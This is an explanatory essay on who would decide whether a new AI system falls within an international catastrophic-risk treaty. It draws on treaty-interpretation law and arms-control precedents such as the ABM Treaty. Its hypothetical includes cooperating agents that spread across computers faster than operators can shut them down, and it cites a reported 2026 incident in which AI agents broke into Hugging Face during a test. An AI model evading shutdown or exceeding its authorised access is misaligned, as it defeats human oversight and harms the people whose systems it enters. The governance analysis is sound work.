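# Who Decides Whether a New AI System Falls Within an International Agreement on Catastrophic Risk

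## The question and a test case

An international agreement on catastrophic AI risk would be a treaty under which states ban, limit or inspect AI systems that could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. No such agreement is in force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals instead with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A treaty on catastrophic risk would have to define the systems it covers, and the definition would quickly become outdated, because developers release new kinds of system within months and treaties take years to negotiate. Eventually one party would run a system that the definition does not clearly include or exclude, and another party would object. The result would be a scope dispute, which is a disagreement between parties over whether a thing or activity falls within a treaty's definitions.

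Each state could decide for itself whether a new system is covered, or the treaty could give that decision to a conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all its member states. Other candidates are a board of scientists, a technical secretariat (the permanent staff that runs a treaty's declarations, inspections and classifications), a small executive council of a few states, and an international court. They differ in their interpretive authority, the power to interpret a treaty in a way that others must accept or at least weigh. None of them has been tested under an AI treaty, so the evidence has to come from drafts, such as the agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and from older treaties on weapons, chemicals, labour, trade and the environment.

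### The model clause and the test system

Suppose that a treaty contains the following definition, which is invented, as is the dispute about it. It is the model clause.

> "Covered system" means any AI system whose training makes it capable of causing mass death or escaping human control.

State A and State B are both parties to the treaty. State B runs thousands of AI agents, programs that each use an AI model to pursue a task over many steps. Each model is harmless alone. But the agents divide up work, check one another's results and share what they find. Together they can do things that none of them can do separately, such as design a pathogen or spread across computers faster than their operators can shut them down. The danger appears only at run time, when the operators set the agents to work together and use a great deal of computing power. State A says that the treaty covers this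 test system, and State B says that it does not.

The case is less remote than it may sound. In summer 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Whether each of those agents would have been harmless alone is a separate question.

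The states disagree about the meaning of two words, one of which is "system". State A argues that a system, in ordinary English, is a set of parts that work together, so thousands of cooperating agents are one system in the same way that thousands of servers are one data centre. State B points to the words that follow. The treaty refers to a system "whose training" makes it capable, which suggests that each system has its own training, and that fits a single model much better than a large group of them. On this reading, each model is assessed separately, and all of State B's several thousand models fall outside the treaty.

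The states also disagree about "training". In machine learning, this is the phase before use in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. State B says that each model was harmless after training and that the dangerous ability came later, from cooperation and run-time computing. State A replies that the agents can plan, write code and share out tasks only because they learned to in training.

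The underlying disagreement is about causation. If training "makes" a system capable only when training is enough by itself, State B seems to be right. If training "makes" a system capable whenever the ability would not exist without it, State A is right. But everything that any AI system can do depends on training, so on State A's reading the word would no longer exclude anything, and the drafters presumably included it for a reason.

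State A has to win on both words, but its argument about one makes the other harder to support. If the whole group is the system, as State A claims, it is harder to identify any training that the group received, unless State B's developers trained the agents to work with one another.

### Four questions that get confused

Whether the developers did that is a question about the machine, and reading the treaty won't answer it. Scope disputes tend to combine four distinct questions, and the parties sometimes have good reason not to separate them.

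Interpretation concerns what the words mean, such as whether "system" can include a group. A lawyer can work on that without knowing anything about State B's data centres. Fact-finding concerns what the machine can do. This work is technical, because somebody needs access to the agents and has to choose how many to run, for how long and with which tools. Application means deciding whether the words fit the machine. Suppose both states accept that "system" covers agents working as a unit, and both accept the same logs, in which most of the agents exchange messages constantly and a few hundred hardly ever do. Someone still has to judge whether those agents form a unit, because the agreed meaning and the logs don't settle it. Amendment concerns whether the words should change. A person can believe that a sensible treaty would cover the test system and also that this one leaves it out.

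The confusion does the most harm when a finding of fact depends on an unstated interpretation. Testers who examine the agents one at a time and report that they are harmless have adopted State B's reading of "system" before they start, just as testers who switch on ten thousand at once have adopted State A's. They may not notice that they have made this choice, and a reader of the results would see only a technical finding.

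The parties openly dispute where interpretation ends and amendment begins. State A will call its position an interpretation, because interpreting the agreement only clarifies what State B has already accepted and so needs no new consent. State B will object that the position is really an amendment.

Application is the easiest of the four to overlook, since in practice it often appears in the same document as interpretation. But the parties can do one without the other. They might agree that the test system falls under the treaty without saying what "system" means, and then they would have the same argument about the next unusual machine.

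### Binding, persuasive and provisional readings

The force of an answer to any of these questions also depends on who gives it. A party must follow a binding reading even if it thinks the reading is wrong. All the parties acting together can produce a binding reading (lawyers call this an authentic interpretation), and a treaty can give the same power to a smaller body. A binding reading may apply to only some states. A judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, binds only the states in the case, so a ruling between State A and State B would be at most persuasive in a later dispute between two other parties.

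A persuasive reading is one that others ought to consider but may reject. A scientific board's opinion would normally be of this sort, as would a secretariat's guidance note or a statement by a group of worried governments. Such readings can still influence states. A state that distrusts a court may ignore its binding ruling but change course when engineers it respects say the danger is real.

A provisional reading holds until someone with the power to overrule it does so. Suppose the secretariat may list the test system as covered until the conference of the parties next meets, eleven months later. State B would have to comply in the meantime. This power might be modest in a treaty about ships or warehouses, but it could easily be the most important one in a treaty about AI, since State B may have replaced the agents and lost interest in the argument by the time the conference meets. If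 nobody has the power to give a provisional reading, State B's own view prevails for those eleven months, because State B operates the system and nobody can tell it to stop.

### The rules for reading a treaty

Whoever decides will start from the same rules of interpretation, which are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Vienna Convention took effect in 1980.

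Under Article 31(1), an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their "ordinary meaning", taken "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, the annexes and agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. In the invented dispute, an annex that measured systems by the computing used in a single training run would help State B. A preamble about the dangers of "AI in all its forms" would help State A, as would the treaty's purpose of preventing catastrophe. But purpose alone cannot settle the question, because the treaty would then cover every dangerous AI system and the drafters could have left the definition out.

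Article 31(3) requires interpreters to take three more things into account, together with the context. The first is any subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application. The second is subsequent practice, meaning conduct in applying the treaty, which counts under this paragraph only if it establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. If all the parties, including State B, had spent three years declaring groups of agents as single systems, State A would have a strong case. The third is any relevant rule of international law that applies between the parties. "Taken into account" is weaker than "followed", but how much weaker is a hard question. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties* records a decade of work by this UN body of jurists, at first under the title "Treaties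 over time". The Commission adopted its conclusions in 2018, and the General Assembly brought them to the attention of states that December.

Under Article 31(4), a term can also have a special meaning "if it is established that the parties so intended", so the state that wants the special meaning has to prove it. State A might say that "training" ordinarily means anything that builds a skill, including practice on the job, so agents that improve by working together are still in training. State B would want the narrower sense that engineers use. It could try to prove that the parties intended this as a special meaning, but it would probably have more success arguing that the engineers' sense is the ordinary one in a technical treaty.

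After applying Article 31, interpreters may turn to Article 32, which allows them to use supplementary means, chiefly the records of the negotiation and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. They may use these to confirm a meaning they have already reached, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". If the records showed that a delegation had proposed the words "or group of systems" and the others had rejected them, State B would rely heavily on that rejection. State A would argue that it is absurd for a treaty against mass death to exempt a machine that can cause it merely because the machine is made up of separate systems. State B would answer that treaties often contain gaps, and that a gap does not make the result absurd.

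Under Article 33, when a treaty has authentic texts in several languages, each text has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the agreement had an English and a Chinese text, State A and State B could argue over the two words for "training".

None of these articles specifies the date at which a term's ordinary meaning should be determined. Reading a term by its meaning when it is applied, rather than when the treaty was made, is called evolutionary interpretation. This method would be unusually hard to use on a definition of AI systems.

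The rules also apply to states that never joined the Vienna Convention. The International Court of Justice treats Articles 31 to 33 as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. The United Nations lists 119 parties to the Convention, including China; the United States signed it but never ratified it. In 2002, the Court applied Articles 31 and 32 as custom to an 1891 treaty in a dispute between Indonesia and Malaysia over two small islands off Borneo, although Indonesia was not a party to the Convention. In a 2016 judgment between Nicaragua and Colombia, it described all three articles as customary law.

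Article 39 also allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Unless a multilateral treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 requires that all parties be notified of a proposed amendment and allowed to take part in negotiating it, but the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. Suppose that State A and forty other states add "including any group of cooperating agents" to the model clause and State B stays out. The old clause still governs between State A and State B, so the test system's status between them is unchanged. The amendment might even weaken State A's case, because State B could argue that the new words would have been unnecessary if the old ones already covered groups. A treaty can avoid this problem by providing that amendments adopted by majority vote bind every party, if states are willing to sign such a treaty.

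### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are talking about AI a great deal but have not begun to draft a clause. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017.

The main text of that week was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at its launch. They asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not call for a binding treaty or specify who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. At a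 New York forum that month, co-sponsored by Aguirre's institute, ministers and UN officials did urge states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument, but on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons.

President Trump, by contrast, rejected global control of the technology and announced that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*. Days later, the White House said that President Xi of China had also agreed to the name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far outperform people, whereas the White House uses it for AI in general. A treaty that used the term would therefore invite an argument over whether the parties intended a special meaning under Article 31(4).

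The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but also that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), which draws on an NBC interview. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding about military AI. He said in one sentence that the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two phrases differ in scope, since a drone that picks out one truck falls within the first and perhaps outside the second.

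Others want something more formal. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A week later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends. It does not define which systems the guardrails would apply to.

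Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) backs the British effort but warns that it needs the support of both the United States and China.

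## When each state interprets the treaty for itself

Many treaties do not name anyone to interpret them. Each party then acts on its own reading, which no other party has to accept. An arbitral tribunal said in 1978 that, unless a particular treaty provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States".

That case was itself a dispute about what an agreement covered. France and the United States had an agreement on air services, and Pan Am wanted to move its Paris passengers onto a smaller plane in London. France thought the agreement did not allow this, so French police surrounded one of the planes at Orly airport and kept the passengers from getting off. The United States thought it did, and prepared to ban some Air France flights in return. The tribunal sided with the United States, but it could rule only because both governments had agreed to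 arbitration.

The default does not make every reading correct. The rules in the Vienna Convention still apply, and a state that misreads a treaty in good faith still breaches it. Other parties may then take countermeasures, which means suspending obligations that they owe to that state until it complies. They do this at their own risk, because if their reading was the wrong one, they are the ones in breach. Where no court has jurisdiction, the question can stay open indefinitely. (Some treaties go further and let a state judge for itself whether its security excuses it from an obligation, which gives its opinion a legal force that an ordinary reading lacks.)

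### Lasers under a missile treaty

The closest precedent for applying an old definition to a new technology comes from the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 (text online from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). The two countries agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's long-range nuclear missiles, so that neither would need to build more missiles to overwhelm a defence. Each could protect two areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per area.

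Article II of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defines an ABM system by its purpose, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It describes such a system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III forbids deployment outside the permitted areas. Article V forbids even developing or testing ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land.

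The negotiators knew that future technologies, such as lasers, might do the work of interceptor missiles. They addressed this possibility in Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the treaty. If systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement by amendment. The statement did not specify what either side could do with such a system before they agreed on limits.

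In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that included weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said publicly that the treaty allowed the United States to test new space-based defences as well as research them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supplied the legal argument for this interpretation, which became known as the broad reading.

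On the broad reading, Article II covers only systems made of the three listed components, in the forms that existed in 1972. If it already covered lasers, Article III would forbid deploying them, and Agreed Statement D would have had no purpose. The statement also provides for discussing limits after new systems are created, which implies that creating them is allowed. So a party could develop and test a laser weapon in space, and would need the other party's agreement only to deploy it.

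Defenders of the narrow reading relied on the functional definition in Article II. They argued that a laser that destroys missiles in flight is "a system to counter" them, and that the word "currently" shows the list of components only described the technology of 1972. On this reading, Article V forbids every kind of space-based system. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose, because Article V does not restrict the development of fixed land-based systems. A party could develop and test a laser at a permitted test range on the ground, but it would need an amendment before deploying one.

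Both sides relied on the rule that drafters do not include words for no reason. The broad reading made "currently" nearly redundant, and the narrow reading made part of Agreed Statement D nearly redundant too. The narrow reading still fits the text better, because the statement opens by giving its purpose as "to insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems outside the permitted areas. That purpose makes little sense unless the obligation already applied to future systems.

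The US government's statements in 1972 also count against the broad reading. When it submitted the treaty for Senate approval, the State Department (1972) explained that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function" and that the treaty would not permit anyone to deploy a system made of new components. It also described the ban on developing and testing space-based systems without any exception for new technology. Supporters of the broad reading did have one good point, that the passage on future systems mentions only deployment.

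### What restrained the United States

The Soviets said that carrying out the US programme would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in 1972, complained that the new, broad reading would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO opposed it too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. But Paul Nitze, who had served on Smith's delegation, came to accept the broad reading.

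Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the government considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the narrow one in practice. The Christian Science Monitor described these weeks as a series of "mixed signals", because Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle had just backed McFarlane.

The concession barely restricted US plans at the time. Shultz said that the narrow reading allowed the tests the United States had planned. An internal US paper, which the State Department later published in its historical series, concluded that this reading was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress fully funded it. The paper also warned that reading sentences in isolation might not benefit the United States, because it wanted to hold the Soviets to the same treaty.

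The paper's example was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, but this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use that another agreed statement exempted from a limit on large radars. Moscow was classifying its own radar to suit itself, much as Washington was doing with its own systems, and a loose American reading of the treaty would have made the American complaint harder to press. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

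The dispute damaged diplomacy. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that SDI be confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

The strongest opposition to the broad reading came from the US Senate. In 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired its Armed Services Committee, produced a legal analysis concluding that the treaty prohibited the kind of testing the Pentagon wanted. Sofaer reconsidered and reached his earlier conclusion again in a 300-page study, which Reagan sent to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that Sofaer found the treaty ambiguous and held that the Senate had received a misleading account of its meaning before ratification. Congress's refusal to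 pay for tests outside the narrow reading mattered more than either study.

Sofaer's position disturbed senators because their consent to any treaty would mean very little if the executive branch could describe the treaty one way to win that consent and another way fifteen years later. In May 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its consent to the INF Treaty, under which the two countries would eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. That shared understanding rests first on the text and then on what the president's representatives told the Senate. To adopt a different interpretation, a president would need the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol, or else a statute. Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty,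 and the Senate has applied the same principle to later arms control treaties.

The condition bound only the United States. It gave the Soviet Union no new rights and did not limit how the Soviets could interpret the INF Treaty. Senators wanted an assurance from the Soviets as well, and before the vote the two governments exchanged notes confirming that the treaty covered missiles carrying weapons based on current or future technologies. The two governments had learned from the earlier dispute to settle the question of new technology in writing while both still wanted the treaty.

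Under the first President Bush the two sides still disagreed about tests in space, according to *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the broad reading would make missile defence research faster and more cost-effective. The broad reading was official US policy for almost eight years, but in that time the government never carried out a test that depended on it. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Clinton's Defense Department had ended SDI.

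### What a joint commission could do

The ABM Treaty had a body for arguments over its interpretation, the Standing Consultative Commission. Under Article XIII, the parties would use it to "consider" questions of compliance and ambiguous situations, and would supply information "on a voluntary basis". The commission consisted of the two governments, so it could produce an interpretation only if both agreed.

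The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes agreed on how to read the treaty. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists an agreed statement from 1978 and a common understanding about air defence radars at test ranges from June 1985, four months before McFarlane spoke. It was harder to draw a line between strategic missile defences, which the treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not, and the two sides worked on this for years. The *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records the outline that Clinton and President Yeltsin agreed in March 1997, which set numerical limits. When testing the faster kinds of interceptor, neither side would use a target missile that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Both also promised not to develop, test or deploy space-based interceptors against shorter-range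 missiles, or substitutes based on "other physical principles".

The governments signed the full texts that September, but the texts never took effect. The treaty itself ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI, a research group on nuclear threats.

New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a clause for new technology. Under Article V(2), a party that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise the question in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. The other party had to discuss the question but did not have to delay deploying the weapon during the talks. The commission could not declare a weapon to be a new kind, or extend any limit to it, without both parties' consent.

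The United States and Russia each had weapons they wanted to keep out of New START. When the US Senate approved the treaty in December 2010, it recorded an understanding that future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range would not count as new kinds of arm unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. In March 2018, President Putin presented several unusual nuclear weapons. One was Avangard, a glider that travels most of the way at hypersonic speed after a rocket releases it. Two others, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile, are powered by small nuclear reactors.

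Russia accepted that New START covered Avangard and showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. It could have argued otherwise, because the treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and Avangard glides. But Russia was putting the glider on a type of missile it had already declared, and it would have had trouble explaining why that missile no longer counted. American officials wanted the treaty to cover Poseidon and Burevestnik too. Russian diplomats replied that these weapons had nothing to do with the categories in the treaty and that bringing them in would require an amendment. This argument, which State B also makes in the invented dispute, kept the weapons out of the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and Putin announced tests of both weapons in October 2025. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with the question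 unresolved.

### Narrowing a rule alone

One state can also narrow a shared rule without claiming that anything new has appeared. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of export guidelines that 35 countries apply to missiles and drones. The guidelines are not a treaty, so a country that departs from them breaks a political commitment rather than a legal obligation. The strictest category covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should approve these exports only rarely, under a "strong presumption" of denial.

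The United States tried to persuade the other members to relax this rule for slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and they did not agree. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of large drones like exports of crewed military aircraft rather than missiles.

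The definition did not change. It refers expressly to unmanned aircraft and sets no speed limit, so the American argument was weaker than Sofaer's, which at least relied on words in the treaty. The guidelines leave each export decision to the government concerned, and the United States presented its changes as a use of that discretion. Other members could complain, or relax their own export controls to compete. A treaty would have given them a legal claim, but they would still have needed a body to hear it.

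### Renaming the technology

A government may also change what a word means in its own law. When President Trump announced a new name for AI at the UN in September 2026, he hoped the rest of the world would adopt it too, Stan reported. The same day, an official in the State Department's bureau for international organisations told staff to replace "artificial intelligence" in "our documents and positions", according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026).

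Trump signed an executive order on the name a week later, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its definition clause, which Bello (2026) quotes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had by statute. That statutory definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, is very wide. It covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define.

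The definition may change again. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The renaming does not apply to existing rules, contracts and grants.

Suppose a treaty banned the development of "superintelligence" without defining it. If US officials read the word in the executive order's sense rather than the researchers' narrower one, the treaty would ban spam filters. No government would have agreed to that, so the officials could argue that the clause was only a general aspiration, or that each state had to choose which systems it applied to. A duty to report every "superintelligence" would also fail, because a state could comply by reporting thousands of harmless systems along with the dangerous ones.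 Bello argues that if every AI system is already "superintelligence", the word can no longer mark where closer checks should begin.

A definition in the treaty would prevent most of this. A definition that all the parties signed is the best proof of a special meaning under Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. An executive order is one government's act, so it cannot amend a definition that others accepted or count as an agreement between the parties about what the definition means. US agencies might still follow the order when deciding what to report, but the United States would then be in breach.

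Because the order predates the treaty, any state that now signed an undefined ban on "super intelligence" with the United States would know how the US government used the term. An interpreter could consider that under Article 32 as one of the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. A government that changed its use of the term after joining would have a poor case for imposing the change on the other parties.

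Diplomats have already started to avoid the term "AI". At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026, the US Treasury pressed for "super intelligence" in the statement of the fund's steering committee. According to 金融界's *美国推动全球“AI”改口“SI”，谋求写入国际货币基金组织声明* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of a Reuters story, the possible solutions were neutral wording or a statement by the chair alone. Bello reports that the meeting ended with both, in a chair's statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies". Unlike a communiqué, a treaty would need to define that phrase. The renaming would affect the model clause less, because its label, "covered system", has only the meaning that the definition gives it. If US negotiators insisted on changing "AI system" to "SI system", the most important step would be to state in writing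 that the two terms mean the same thing.

### State A and State B without an interpreter

Suppose that the treaty containing the model clause names no interpreter. State B's lawyers conclude that "system" means a single model and that none of its models is dangerous by itself, so State B declares nothing and keeps its agents running. State A's lawyers conclude that the treaty forbids running a group of agents like State B's, but in practice their reading restrains only State A. Letting each state interpret the treaty for itself therefore favours whichever party reads its own obligations most narrowly. State A can try to keep to its reading while State B builds better agents, but sooner or later someone in its own government will question that choice.

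State A could respond in several ways, but none would establish what "system" means. It could ask for evidence of what the agents do together, but State B could refuse unless the treaty required it to answer. Satellites could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk, but a data centre running thousands of cooperating agents looks the same from above as one running thousands of separate chatbots. State A could take countermeasures, such as suspending inspections of its own laboratories, but it would itself be in breach if State B turned out to be right. It could also withdraw, or take protective action on its own, which the MIRI draft would allow in some circumstances.

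The ABM dispute gives some reason to expect restraint from State B, but the United States was under pressure to show restraint. Congress controlled funding and remembered what officials had told it in 1972, and allies objected in public. The United States also wanted to enforce the same treaty against the Soviet radar. State B might have no such legislature or allies, but it would have a similar reason for caution if State A also ran large groups of agents, because State B's narrow reading would exempt those too.

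The bigger difference is timing. The weapons that the broad reading would have permitted were years from working, so Washington could follow the narrow reading without giving up its legal theory. State B's agents already work, and following State A's reading would mean switching them off. The argument over the ABM Treaty lasted eight years, and many generations of AI systems would be replaced during an argument that long.

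Better drafting could help even without an interpreter. Before ratification, State A could have asked State B to confirm in writing that "system" includes groups of agents, as the United States did with the Soviet Union over future weapons on INF missiles. That works only for technologies that somebody has thought of. For others, the parties could add a clause like Article V(2) of New START or Agreed Statement D. Neither of those provisions has a rule for what happens during the talks, so the new clause would add that a system that can do what the treaty forbids counts as covered until the parties agree otherwise. State B would then have to stop its project before the dispute was settled. But State A could use the same clause to halt any State B project it found inconvenient, by alleging a dangerous capability and withholding its agreement.

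## Decisions by the conference of the parties

When a rule lasts until the parties agree otherwise, parties to a treaty with many members usually reach that agreement at the conference of the parties. The conference typically meets every year or two and adopts decisions about how the treaty should work. National parliaments do not normally have to ratify these decisions. A decision can still change how states must read the treaty if it amounts to a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, or if the treaty expressly empowers the conference to interpret it.

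### When a decision counts as an agreement

The general rule is in Conclusion 11 of the 2018 conclusions, which the International Law Commission (2022) published in its yearbook with commentary. The effect of a decision depends primarily on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure, so an interpreter starts with those. If the treaty does not make the decision binding, the interpreter has to ask what the parties were trying to do, because often they were not interpreting the treaty. For example, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention once agreed on a list of ways to pay for regulating tobacco products, such as licence fees for manufacturers. They implied that these fees were compatible with the convention, but they did not say what any of its terms meant.

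A decision that does address meaning, whatever its title or form, counts under Article 31(3) only so far as it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties", meaning all of them. The clearest case is a unanimous vote in which every party takes part, but conferences usually decide by consensus, which means that no delegation formally objects. A government may stay silent because it agrees, or because it is saving its objections for another agenda item. The Commission therefore added that consensus does not by itself prove agreement in substance.

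In 2002, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were trying to adopt guiding principles on invasive species when Australia formally objected. The president of the conference declared the decision adopted anyway and promised to record the objection. The UN's Legal Counsel later advised that a party can join a consensus while stating that it does not accept the substance of the text. It is debatable whether a conference can reach consensus over a formal objection, but a decision adopted that way is plainly not an agreement between all the parties.

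Governments can also agree to a result without accepting the reasoning behind it. The Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, required three-quarters of "the Parties who accepted" an amendment to ratify it, but it was unclear which parties to count. UN lawyers favoured counting current parties. In 2011 the conference decided by consensus to count only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted. Many delegations described such conferences as the "ultimate authority" on what a convention means. Japan joined the consensus but put on record that it preferred the lawyers' method and accepted the other only in this instance. The decision settled how to count ratifications under the Basel Convention, but it would be weak evidence of Japan's views about any other treaty.

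Interpreters should also look at what the parties do after a decision. If they keep applying the treaty in different ways, they probably did not think the decision had settled the treaty's meaning. Even if the parties did agree on the meaning, their agreement is not necessarily binding, according to the International Law Commission. An interpreter has to give it appropriate weight alongside the treaty's text and purpose. A decision that some parties reject carries even less weight, but it may count as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32.

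Conclusion 11 does not cover conferences that are organs of an international organisation, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). Agreements between all the parties still matter there, but the organisation's rules and practice can also affect how states read its founding treaty. An AI treaty that set up an agency would probably fall into this category.

### Whales and 1.5 degrees

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which the International Court of Justice decided in March 2014, Australia relied on decisions that Japan had voted against. Japan was killing whales in the Southern Ocean under a programme called JARPA II. The whaling convention allows governments to permit killing "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that JARPA II did not qualify. It cited resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, where all the parties to the convention have a seat, as proof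 that the parties had agreed to allow killing only when other research methods would not work.

The Court disagreed. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of every party, and in particular without Japan's, so they could neither be a subsequent agreement nor establish one through practice. Other resolutions had passed by consensus, but these only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible and did not make killing a last resort.

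Judge Greenwood (2014), in *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, noted that only ten of the 40 resolutions Australia referred to had passed by consensus, the last in 1994. A 2005 resolution criticising JARPA II had passed by 30 votes to 27. Greenwood wrote that such votes showed that the parties did not agree. The whaling convention had a separate procedure for binding rules, which required a three-quarters majority and let any state opt out by objecting. If recommendations passed by a simple majority had a similar effect, states could bring in changes "through the back door" that they had failed to get through the proper procedure.

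Japan lost the case instead because the Court found that the programme's design was not reasonable for its stated scientific aims. The resolutions still had some influence, because parties to the convention had a duty to cooperate with the commission, and Japan should therefore have given "due regard" to recommendations about non-lethal methods. A state that loses a vote may thus have to explain why it is not following the majority, even if the decision does not bind it.

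Eleven years later, in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice accepted two conference decisions as subsequent agreements. One of the treaties it considered was the Paris Agreement, which aims to hold global warming to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court said in paragraph 184 that conference decisions can create binding obligations if the treaty provides for it. They can also be subsequent agreements to the extent that they express agreement in substance, a test the Court took from the International Law Commission.

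The Court then applied this test to the temperature goal. At Glasgow in 2021, the parties had recognised that the effects of climate change would be much smaller at 1.5°C of warming than at 2°C, and had resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. In 2023 they repeated this and encouraged one another to set emission targets in line with that limit. The Court found that these decisions expressed agreement in substance about Articles 2 and 4 of the Paris Agreement. It concluded that 1.5°C was now the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal".

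This is a generous reading of both decisions. At Glasgow, the parties resolved "to pursue efforts", which is almost exactly what the treaty already said, and they did not say they were interpreting it. A commentary on Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* page criticises the Court for not explaining how to recognise agreement in substance, and raises the question of where interpretation ends and amendment begins. It also predicts that diplomats will argue even longer over the wording of decisions, since a court may later treat a political compromise as law.

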